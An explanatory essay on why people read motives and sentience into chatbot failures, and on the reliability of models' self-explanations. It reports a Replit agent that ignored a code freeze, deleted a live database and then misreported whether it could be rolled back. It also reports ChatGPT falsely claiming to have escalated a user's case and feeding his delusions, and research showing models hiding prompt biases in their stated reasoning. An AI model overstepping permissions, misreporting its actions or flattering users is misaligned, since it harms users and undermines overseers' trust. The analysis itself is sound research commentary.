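Troponin is a protein that appears in the blood after heart damage. A patient who scores at least 2 sees the specialist that day. One patient scores 1.5 for being over 65 and having an abnormal heart trace. A blood test then shows raised troponin, which brings the score to 2.5, and the nurse can tell a colleague exactly which fact changed the decision.

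The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends seeing the same patient quickly and gives plausible reasons. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, the chatbot answers that it depends on the overall picture. The staff can keep asking, but they can't check which facts led to the recommendation. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a fluent answer to "why?" is no substitute for something users can change and test.

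The researchers didn't study whether people in this position turn to motives, but the customer with forty identical lines has a similar problem. Nothing on the screen points to a cause the customer could test, whereas "it's stalling" at least suggests something to try. The engineer has another explanation, but a study of chatbot users found that technical knowledge doesn't always stop people from talking about motives.

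### Manipulation or text prediction?

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret manipulative replies from chatbots. They interviewed 34 people about eleven scenarios, showing them a manipulative reply and a neutral one for each. In one scenario, the chatbot claims to be a licensed mental health counsellor. In others, it lavishes praise on the user or gives a very long answer to a question about a simple coding bug. These replies pose the same problem of interpretation as malfunctions, even if they aren't necessarily malfunctions themselves, because a company may have designed the behaviour or it may have emerged from training unintentionally.

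Some participants thought that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. Still others acknowledged that it had no inner states but described its replies as though it cared, wanted something or was disappointed. One participant, looking at academic references that the chatbot had probably invented, described it as "hallucinating... making things up to look authoritative". "Hallucinating" is a common technical term for producing false statements and doesn't imply a goal on its own, but "to look authoritative" is a goal and would count as a reason in Malle's scheme.

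How a reply affected people also influenced how they explained it. Some participants found the long answer about the coding bug a waste of time and were more inclined to suspect that the chatbot was designed to behave that way. Others got the information they needed and saw the length as thoroughness. This fits evidence that people more readily look for an agent when something goes badly for them.

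Shi and colleagues also asked who was responsible. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When it produced the dubious references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. The same people judged both scenarios, so the shift from company to model must have come from the scenarios rather than differences between participants. A false claim of a licence may look like something somebody set up, and an invented reference more like an error in the product. In the scenario with excessive praise, six people blamed the user, and one participant commented that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

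Some participants blamed the model without citing a motive. One said that it "might have bias", and another that responding to input was simply its nature. Some of those who blamed the company attributed a motive to the company instead. One said that it had intentionally made the model behave this way, an explanation that can treat the chatbot as purely mechanical. Another participant, who suspected a technical issue, hesitated to blame anyone.

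Shi and colleagues argue that people's explanations shape their judgements of responsibility. The interviews are consistent with this, but people could also decide whom to blame first and then choose an explanation to match. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could show all participants the same reply, tell some that the company designed it and others that it emerged from training, and compare whom they blame.

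### The chatbot that counted three e's

In September 2026, a content creator called Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It said three. It then spelled the word aloud correctly, with all four e's, and said three again. It kept giving the same answer as Husk continued to object. Landymore (2026) reported the exchange for the website Futurism in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*.

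The article describes the chatbot much like a difficult person, but it also gives a cause. An OpenAI employee told Husk that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question to a more powerful one, but it hadn't in this case. The table sorts some of the article's wording.

| Wording in the article | What it suggests | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "gaslight" | The chatbot wants the user to doubt what he can plainly hear | Intentional |
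| "hellbent on being right" | It wants to win the argument | Intentional |
| "snaps", "sulks" | It is irritated or resentful | Intentional |
| "hallucinating" | It produces false statements | Mechanical, despite the mental word |
| An older model answered and didn't delegate | A weaker system handled the question | Mechanical |

"Gaslight" and "hellbent" suggest a reason for the behaviour. "Snaps" and "sulks" are strictly descriptions, but they also explain the behaviour by suggesting a feeling behind it. If the article had used "says" instead of "sulks" for the chatbot's final "No, it's still three", it would have reported the same event without suggesting resentment. The mechanical account also uses human language, such as "delegate", a word for what managers do.

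Word choices like these are weak evidence of what a writer believes. Thellman and de Graaf note that people give explanations partly to influence an audience, not only because they are curious about the cause. In the body of the article, the chatbot "effectively tries" to gaslight the user. The headline uses "Straight Up Tries", which is funnier but drops the qualification, and a reader who sees only the headline gets a motive and no cause.

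The older model doesn't explain everything. Thellman and de Graaf point out that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. Using a weaker model is a reasonable explanation for why the chatbot said three rather than four. Language models take in text or sound as tokens rather than letters, so they are known to have trouble counting letters. But viewers may have wanted to know why the chatbot kept insisting when it could have checked. Calling it stubborn answers that question, which the model's age mostly leaves unexplained.

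This question may also have a mechanical answer. By the end of the exchange, the chatbot had answered "three" several times, and a model that continues a conversation may well continue that pattern. Nobody has shown that this happened here. Husk asked the OpenAI employee why the system hadn't passed the question to the stronger model when the user told it to check its answer, and the employee called this a "good point". The chatbot may have seemed stubborn partly because the system didn't treat a user's objection as a signal to use that model.

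### The winter break hypothesis

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users called OpenAI's GPT-4 model lazy, complaining that it had started giving shorter answers and leaving parts of programs for them to write. The word "lazy" implies that the model could do the work but didn't want to, rather than that it had become less capable. In December, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change wasn't intentional.

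Some users then proposed that the model was taking a winter break. ChatGPT's hidden instructions include the date, and the training text presumably contains many signs that people do less work in December. A model that had learned this pattern might write less when given a December date. This explanation is mechanical, even though it sounds like a joke about motives, because it requires only a learned connection between dates and the length of texts.

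It could also be tested by anyone with access to the model. Rob Lynch, a developer, repeatedly sent GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request, telling it that the month was either May or December, and collected 477 replies for each. The December replies were about 5% shorter on average, and a difference that large would very rarely arise by chance. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, repeated the test with a sample of 80 and found no statistically significant difference.

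The failed replication weakens the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. If the true difference was as large as the one Lynch found, a comparison with 80 replies for each date would miss it about four times in ten. But Lynch used only one request, so the result might not hold for others. A reduction of 5% would also be hard to notice in everyday use, so even a real effect of the date is unlikely to explain answers that left out whole sections of code.

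Neither test could have shown that the model was lazy. A user who thought it was could have checked, for example, whether it shortened difficult answers more than easy ones of the same length. But a model might also do that because long programs in its training text often contain gaps for the reader to fill in.

In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said should reduce cases of "laziness", where the model didn't complete a task. The company put the word in quotation marks. By then, engineers could use it as a convenient name for a symptom without supposing that the model was avoiding work.

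## When the chatbot explains its own failure

Viewers who saw anger in Heider and Simmel's triangle had to supply it themselves, because the triangle couldn't speak. A chatbot can print "I am frustrated" in the middle of a failure, and a user who asks why it failed gets a fluent answer within seconds. This answer is a self-explanation, a model's account of its own behaviour. It gives the user a ready-made motive or feeling that seems to come from the only source with direct knowledge of the cause.

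### The Gemini loops

Between June and early August 2025, users reported that Google's Gemini chatbot berated itself while working on their tasks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) describes a screenshot from June in which Gemini called itself a fool that could no longer be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created.

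The most detailed case comes from a Reddit user who left Gemini to fix a compiler, a program that translates code, and came back to a long log. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*, Gemini first described itself as cautiously optimistic. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool". Over more than 20 further attempts, it called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man" and predicted that it would have a stroke. In its final report it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and the universe. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

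The user titled the post "I am actually terrified". One commenter on similar screenshots, quoted by Engadget, suggested that Gemini had learned from programmers who write this way online when they can't find a bug. Others thought the self-criticism made Gemini seem more human. On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said Gemini was "not having that bad of a day".

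Kilpatrick's mechanical explanation fits the 86 copies well, since loops reinforce themselves. But a loop can repeat any sentence, so looping doesn't explain why this sentence was about disgrace, or why the earlier messages grew gloomier without repeating one another.

Later experiments partly explain the gloom. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. In conversations with eight replies, the largest version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored 5 or higher over 70% of the time. Models from other companies did so less than 1% of the time. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced spirals of self-reproach, but without Gemma's incoherent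 breakdowns.

Soligo and colleagues traced the difference to post-training. Before that stage, Gemma and two models from other developers expressed similar amounts of frustration when they continued the same half-written replies. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The researchers then used 280 pairs of puzzle answers to train Gemma to prefer the calm answer in each pair to the frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and internal signs of negative emotion also fell.

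Adding reassuring remarks to the researchers' messages also helped, lowering Gemma's average score in shorter conversations from 4.3 to 2. A user who treats the chatbot as upset may therefore get a calmer reply and take it as proof that the chatbot was upset. But reassurance also changes the text that the model continues, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Answer thrashing

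Outsiders had only Gemini's text, but Anthropic could look inside its own model during a similar failure, which it calls "answer thrashing". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from training in which the model was calculating the area S of a triangle. It correctly got S = 24 from −½S = −12, but then wrote 48. It wrote that it kept typing 48 by accident, and typed it again. After several more rounds, some in capitals, it wrote "I think a demon has possessed me". In its final answer, it derived 24 again but gave 48 as the result.

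The cause was an error in the training data. The answer key for this problem gave a higher reward for 48, so the model had learned to produce 48 even though its own working led to 24. Anthropic's researchers found a feature, a pattern of internal activity linked to a particular concept or output, that pushed the model towards 48. The feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which translates internal activity into text, described the model as recognising a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

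The model's explanations were partly right. Something other than its current calculation was producing the 48, and "a demon" describes that figuratively. But none of the explanations pointed to a wrong answer key, and "by accident" was misleading, because training had made 48 the likely answer.

In interviews before the model's release, Anthropic asked copies of it about answer thrashing. One described it as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it", which is a much better explanation than a demon. However, the researchers had shown some of the copies a draft of the system card, and the model doesn't carry memories of a training episode into a new conversation. The copy could have formed its view from the draft, as any other reader might.

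Anthropic also found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, and that one for frustration was active in some cases. So the distressed words corresponded to something inside the model, but only loosely. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of episodes in one type of training. The frustration feature was active in a passage that ends with "This is amazing," in which the model struggled with an integral.

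Thrashing itself is far rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports it in around 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. That implies roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6, so its panic feature was active perhaps fifteen times as often as the model thrashed. Anthropic doesn't expect either model to thrash at an appreciable rate in ordinary use.

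The later card also corrects the earlier explanation. Mythos Preview sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, where no wrong answer key was involved. Anthropic now thinks many kinds of memorised sequence can cause thrashing. Averaged over 40 examples, internal patterns for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply at the first wrong word, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. Patterns for "calm" and "content" did the opposite.

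In another episode, a tool that Mythos Preview needed for a simple question returned nothing, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The internal activity pattern for "desperate" built up over these attempts, and the model wrote matching comments in its code, such as "This is getting desperate". Such patterns may or may not justify saying that the model was desperate, but researchers can at least compare them with what it wrote, while most users have no such measurements.

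### The Replit agent's "panic"

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a program that writes software and runs commands for its user. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had acted without permission and had panicked when its database queries came back empty.

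Lemkin shared screenshots of this conversation, and news reports relied heavily on them. Fortune does not quote any log of the commands the agent ran. A chat transcript reliably records what the agent wrote, but each claim it made about its own actions needs separate evidence.

| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted data from the live database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this |
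| It had ignored the freeze | Lemkin reported the freeze, and Masad acknowledged the complaint |
| Nobody could undo the deletion with a rollback | Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers databases |
| It had panicked at the empty results | None in these reports |

According to the documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback would reverse "any database changes". Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. Calling the answer a lie assumes that the agent knew it was false. The agent may just have produced a likely reply to a question about a deleted database, without checking what Replit's system could do. Lemkin also accused it of inventing reports and user data to hide the damage. Invented data can be identified from the output, but a cover-up also requires an intention to hide something.

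The agent's claim that it panicked can be partly checked. A log could show whether empty results came just before the deletion, which would make them a plausible trigger, but it couldn't show that the agent panicked. Researchers would need at least something like Anthropic's measurements for that, and even those are open to dispute. Still, SFist (2025) repeated the agent's own explanation in its headline, which said that the agent "panics".

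Tom's Hardware reports that the agent made its admissions "when pushed". A person who confesses under questioning may be revealing a secret, but a language model also generates its reply as a continuation of the accusation, and accusations are commonly followed by contrition. Lemkin seems to have drawn a similar lesson. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that next time he would challenge what the agent told him.

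### Asking a model for its reasons

A chatbot will even account for things that never happened. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a conversation in which the user claimed that ChatGPT had advised a start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT had never given this advice, but it apologised anyway. It could do so because an apology needs only a description of the offence, which the user had provided.

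Researchers distinguish between a plausible explanation, which sounds right, and a faithful one, which reflects what produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons why a language model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The model may lack access to the processes behind its answer, and it may generate what the user wants to hear. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer being explained.

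Researchers can see the gap between a chatbot's explanation and the real cause when they planted the cause themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to bias the models' answers. When asked to explain their answers, the models usually gave other reasons and left out the bias. In similar tests, models used hints hidden in the prompt but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. People did the same in experiments that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, confidently giving reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

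Sounding self-critical doesn't make an explanation more reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to work out which author was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models confidently assigned it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led to its choices, whether or not they were correct.

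DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 and opened 108 by thanking the user. But when the models saw the texts without any background information, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate of the six, with 23% of its matches correct (guessing would give 33%). It was also the most confident, at 88% on average. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average confidence of 67%, and mentioned stereotypes in only 18 of 96 explanations.

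The difference between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-4o looks more like one of style than of the number of mistakes. GPT-4o did almost as badly, with 25% correct, but mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of its 114 explanations. Once Lee had revealed the ages, any reader could see that formal writing had probably misled the model, so a good diagnosis didn't require access to the model's earlier processing. The study used only three texts and counted words without checking how the models used them, so it is better evidence that a good explanation can accompany poor judgement than of how often this happens.

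Results are more encouraging for explanations that researchers can test. They can ask a model to edit a text so that its own verdict on the text changes, rather than ask for its reasons, and then check whether the edit worked. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are consistently better at this. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in successful edits. The doctor in Pafla and colleagues' clinic had the same kind of question, wanting to know what would happen if only one test result were different.

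### Can a model report its own internal states?

These tests compare a model's explanation with its behaviour. To test whether a model can observe its own internal states, researchers need to know what those states are, and the simplest way is to introduce one themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic using a method called concept injection. Lindsey isolated the model's activity pattern for text in capital letters, using the same kind of subtraction that produces persona vectors. He then added the pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

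Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did detect an injected thought, which seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It mentioned the injection before writing anything about shouting, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, while other Claude models did so less often. In a hundred trials without an injection, production models never claimed to detect one, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Lindsey concludes that the models have some ability to report their internal states, but failure "remain[s] the norm". Even in successful trials, details such as the thought being "overly intense" may be made up.

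Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a malfunction. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the inserted word. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity. But the answer was false, because Lindsey had put the word there. A chatbot that says it meant to do something can therefore be using real internal information and still be wrong.

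Other researchers have since repeated concept injection in open models, with mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large models, from the Qwen and Llama families. When they injected a concept at the most favourable point in the network, Qwen detected it 54% of the time and Llama 32%. Wherever they injected it, neither model named the concept correctly more than 14% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald think the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

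Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, although the researchers had explained the difference. The models may have been responding to anything unusual, whatever its source.

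The ability can vary with model size and training, though. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found signs of it in quite small models, and generally more in larger ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a little extra training enabled a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts it hadn't met in training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that models' reports followed changes to their internal activity even when the visible text stayed the same. It concludes that models do some internal processing of their own state before they answer.

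Models can also fail to report a state that is detectable in their internal activity. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected into three open models a pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. The largest model never named pain in 2,880 trials, yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' internal activity with at least 98% accuracy. The pattern also changed the largest model's choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs at least 80% of the time under the pain pattern and at most 29% under the sadness pattern.

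With extra training, the two smaller models learned to report the state correctly in every test on new tasks, so the information had already been available. In a separate test, Ferrara asked for completions of "I feel". At a typical strength, the pain pattern led to words such as "guilty" or "worthless" in nine out of ten completions, but never to words for physical pain. Self-reproach like Gemini's can therefore have an internal cause that the words don't describe. These results show that the models' reports were a poor guide to a state that affected their behaviour, but not that the models were in pain.

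### What a self-explanation is evidence of

A model's explanation of itself is informative to the extent that the model would have said something else if the facts had been different. Suppose researchers inject a concept into a model in half of their trials. The model reports a concept in 20% of the trials with an injection and in none of the others, which are roughly the rates in Lindsey's experiment. If the model reports a concept, there almost certainly is one. If it reports nothing, the chance of an injection falls only from 50% to about 44% (0.4/0.9). Similarly, a chatbot's denial that anything is wrong would be weak evidence even if its admissions were reliable.

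For ordinary users, the admissions aren't reliable either. Lindsey knew how often the model claimed to detect something when nothing was there, but Lemkin had no way to know how often Replit's agent would write "I panicked" after deleting a database for some other reason. If the agent would write this just as often without anything resembling panic inside it, the words aren't evidence that it panicked. Modest answers have the same problem. Mythos Preview said it didn't know what it was, and Anthropic traced many such statements to training data about uncertainty over AI consciousness.

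A chatbot's claims about its failure are still useful when an engineer can check them outside the conversation. If it says "I deleted the database" or "the queries came back empty," the engineer knows which records to look at, and the claims are worth checking even if the model guessed them. The engineer can't check "I panicked" unless someone can measure the model's internal activity.

Suppose the phone company's customer asks why the chatbot keeps repeating itself, and it answers that it was trying to stop them from leaving. The model's input contains a request to cancel, forty useless lines and an annoyed question, and a confession of stalling is a plausible continuation. But the input might also contain hidden instructions from the company to delay cancellations, in which case the chatbot's answer could come from those instructions. The engineer can check the instructions. If they contain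 nothing about delaying cancellations, the engineer can show the conversation to a different model and ask why the first one repeated itself. If the second model also answers "stalling", the first could have produced its confession from the conversation alone, without any inside knowledge.

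## From odd behaviour to claims of sentience

The customer whose chatbot confessed to stalling may only resent the chatbot. Other users go further and decide that a chatbot is conscious, meaning it has subjective experience, or sentient, meaning it can feel things such as pleasure and pain. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that people often confuse the two. Most experts doubt that current chatbots are either. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody can currently settle the question, because scientists don't agree on a theory of consciousness even for humans.

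### Five steps from a glitch to a belief

One plausible route to believing that a chatbot is sentient has five steps. The chatbot produces a surprising output, the user asks a leading question about it, such as "Are you trying to tell me something?", and the chatbot agrees. The user then reads later glitches as confirmation and finds other people who read them the same way. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

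Surprise seems to make people slightly more likely to see a mind, as Waytz and colleagues found with unpredictable gadgets, but ordinary answers can have the same effect. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites an experiment in which as few as three answers raised people's ratings of a chatbot's mental capacities.

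The content of the output also matters. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot seemed conscious mainly when it reflected on itself or expressed emotion, and less when it seemed to know a lot, though the same cue could have opposite effects on different people. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that strengthens the impression of consciousness. Forty copies of "Let me look into that for you" contain no self-reflection or emotion, but an apology for them might, and Gemini's "I am a disgrace" did.

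It is unclear how often users follow a glitch with a leading question, but chatbots clearly tend to agree with what users suggest. ChatGPT, for example, apologised for advice it had never given about a giraffe. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, and 35% said AI seemed to agree with them too much.

Direct questions about consciousness are a partial exception. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash answered "Are you conscious?" with a plain no, and many other current systems respond similarly. Comșa thinks these denials very probably come from post-training, so they are weak evidence of what the model is. They may still stop some users from concluding that the chatbot is sentient. A long conversation can weaken this effect, as when Qwen encouraged a simulated user who had become convinced that it was conscious.

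The fourth step is mostly conjecture. People do explain away evidence against beliefs they want to keep, and Peters expects some chatbot users to do this. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot is conscious, and expects it to say yes half the time when asked. If a yes would raise that chance to 30%, a no must lower it to 10%, because the two results have to average 20%. A user who takes a yes as a confession, and a no as proof that the company has silenced the chatbot, becomes more convinced either way, which no real evidence could justify.

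Some claims are harder to defend because events outside the conversation can disprove them. In April 2025, Micky Small went to the beach for a sunset date with a writer called Aven, who never came. Aven's absence was much clearer evidence than another strange reply would have been. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* presents Small's belief as one of several delusions among ChatGPT users, and explains that such delusions can develop when a chatbot affirms imaginary ideas.

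People who think a chatbot has feelings may have to look beyond their friends and family for agreement. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports a survey in which almost 70% of Americans agreed that most people important to them think AIs cannot have feelings. Online groups offer a different audience and plausibly strengthen the belief, but people who already hold it are also more likely to join.

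The final belief could be rare even if each step is fairly common. If a tenth of the users who reached each of the last four steps passed it, only 100 out of a million surprised users would end up with that belief.

### ELIZA's users

In the earliest well-known case, the program was working as designed. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it could ask how long they had been unhappy. When it found no word it could use, it fell back on a stock phrase such as "Please go on", which made the failure look like patient listening.

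Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people believed that the program understood them, and Peters quotes him calling this "powerful delusional thinking". The secretary's request is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

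### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, the company's internal chatbot, was sentient. According to *Personality testing of large language models*, he claimed that it could perceive and express thoughts and feelings as a human child can. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that he based the claim on its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google suspended him, and both the company and the scientific community rejected his claim.

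LaMDA was working well, since its developers had built it to talk fluently about almost anything, but its conversation with Lemoine illustrates the second and third steps. In the transcript he published, Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed and added, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person."

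A year earlier, Google had demonstrated LaMDA by having it speak as the dwarf planet Pluto. Its replies in that role included a wish that people knew it was more than a random ball of ice. LaMDA could evidently produce requests for recognition for whatever character it was playing, so its request to Lemoine was poor evidence that it was a person. Lemoine's wording also suggests that he already believed it was sentient when he asked. If so, his belief prompted the leading question, and the answer could only reinforce that belief.

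### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, fits the sequence better because it visibly malfunctioned. Soon after its launch in February 2023, it insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and suggested that the user apologise for disagreeing. Another user asked whether it was sentient and got a long reply that ended by repeating "I am. I am not." over and over. A repetition loop would explain the repeated words, which were about existence because the user had asked about sentience.

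Microsoft published an explanation after the first week. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't match its intended tone. It also said that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the tone of the questions. Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns. Later experiments on persona drift in other models give more support to the point about tone than to the points about length, since the latest message affected a model's character more than its character before that message did.

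The journalist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for about two hours. He asked a leading question about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, and the chatbot went along with the idea. It later said that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The conversation unsettled Roose so much that he had trouble sleeping, but he wrote in The New York Times that he knew the chatbot wasn't sentient.

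Other people called on Microsoft to "free Sydney". Some were probably joking, and the slogan alone doesn't show who meant it.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi, and over the following weeks the conversation turned into a supposed mathematical breakthrough, as Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times. With Brooks's permission, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler later analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. ChatGPT also treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

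A stranger glancing at the screen might not have noticed anything wrong, because the replies were fluent and responded to what Brooks had said. The false beliefs Adler describes concern Brooks's discoveries and his importance, so the case is better evidence of how an agreeable chatbot can feed a delusion than of how someone comes to think a chatbot is sentient.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. He asked whether this was true, and it replied that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no way to start a human review and cannot see whether automatic flags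 exist.

This could look like a cover-up or remorse, but a tendency to go along with the user would also explain it. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks while he believed in his discoveries and kept agreeing when he turned against them. The motive that best fits both responses is a wish to please him, which would lead to much the same replies as that tendency.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, the people best placed to give him a mechanical explanation of what had happened, but they sent him standard text. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the second gave general advice about hallucination.

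### The "spiral" communities

In some online communities, sharing the belief is the main activity. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes these communities, where many people posted on behalf of chatbots that had supposedly awakened, mostly versions of ChatGPT running the GPT-4o model. The chatbots had similar personas, which focused heavily on spirals, recursion and mystical language. Users published manifestos written by their chatbots and shared "seeds", pieces of text meant to bring out the same persona in someone else's chatbot.

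Strangers who reported meeting the same mysterious character were often using the same model, and a seed puts the persona's own words into the model's input. Similar results are therefore to be expected, though each report can seem to confirm the others. The mystical themes can also appear without a user who believes in them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, tended to drift into spiritual subjects.

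Persona drift probably contributed to many of these conversations. The users took it for an awakening, though an engineer might have considered it a fault. Lopez worked largely from what people had posted, so her essay can't show how many others tried a seed, got a page of mystical prose and ended the chat.

### How many people think AI is conscious

All of these cases except Bing's arose from fluent output. Surveys can show how common a belief is, but not how individuals reach it. Their results range from 17% to 74%, largely because their questions differ.

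The most widely reported survey is a 2024 paper by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. In July 2023, they had 300 US adults read a short description of ChatGPT and rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not") to 100 ("clearly has"). Participants also rated other mental states, such as planning, reasoning and emotion, and reported how often they used it. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 33% chose 1 and 67% chose a higher number. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more consciousness to it.

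The ratings don't support Colombatto's statement, in the University of Waterloo's announcement, that for most of the public AI consciousness was "already a reality". The 67% includes everyone who chose 2 or more, even people who thought consciousness very unlikely. When Colombatto and colleagues used the same scale with 410 people in the summer of 2024, 57% chose a number above 1, but the average was 21.5 and the median was 6, so at least half of the participants were within five points of the bottom of the scale.

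*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a Polish survey of 1,736 people, also used the scale from 1 to 100 and found that 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. This way of counting produces high figures for simpler machines too. Comșa cites a study in which most people attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner.

Fewer people go as far as saying that sentient AI already exists. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 17% of 1,344 US adults thought so in November 2026. The figure was 18% in 2021 and, according to Anthis and Ladak (2024), about one in five in 2023. The margin of error is around three percentage points, so these results show no clear change. People's ratings of AI's emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but have since returned to their earlier level.

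The 2021 figure is hard to reconcile with any theory that belief in chatbot sentience starts with a malfunction. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and few people had held a long conversation with a large language model. Most of the 18% probably got the idea from fiction, the news or a general view of what computers can do. Their number doesn't seem to have grown in the five years since, even though people have used chatbots much more and must have seen more malfunctions.

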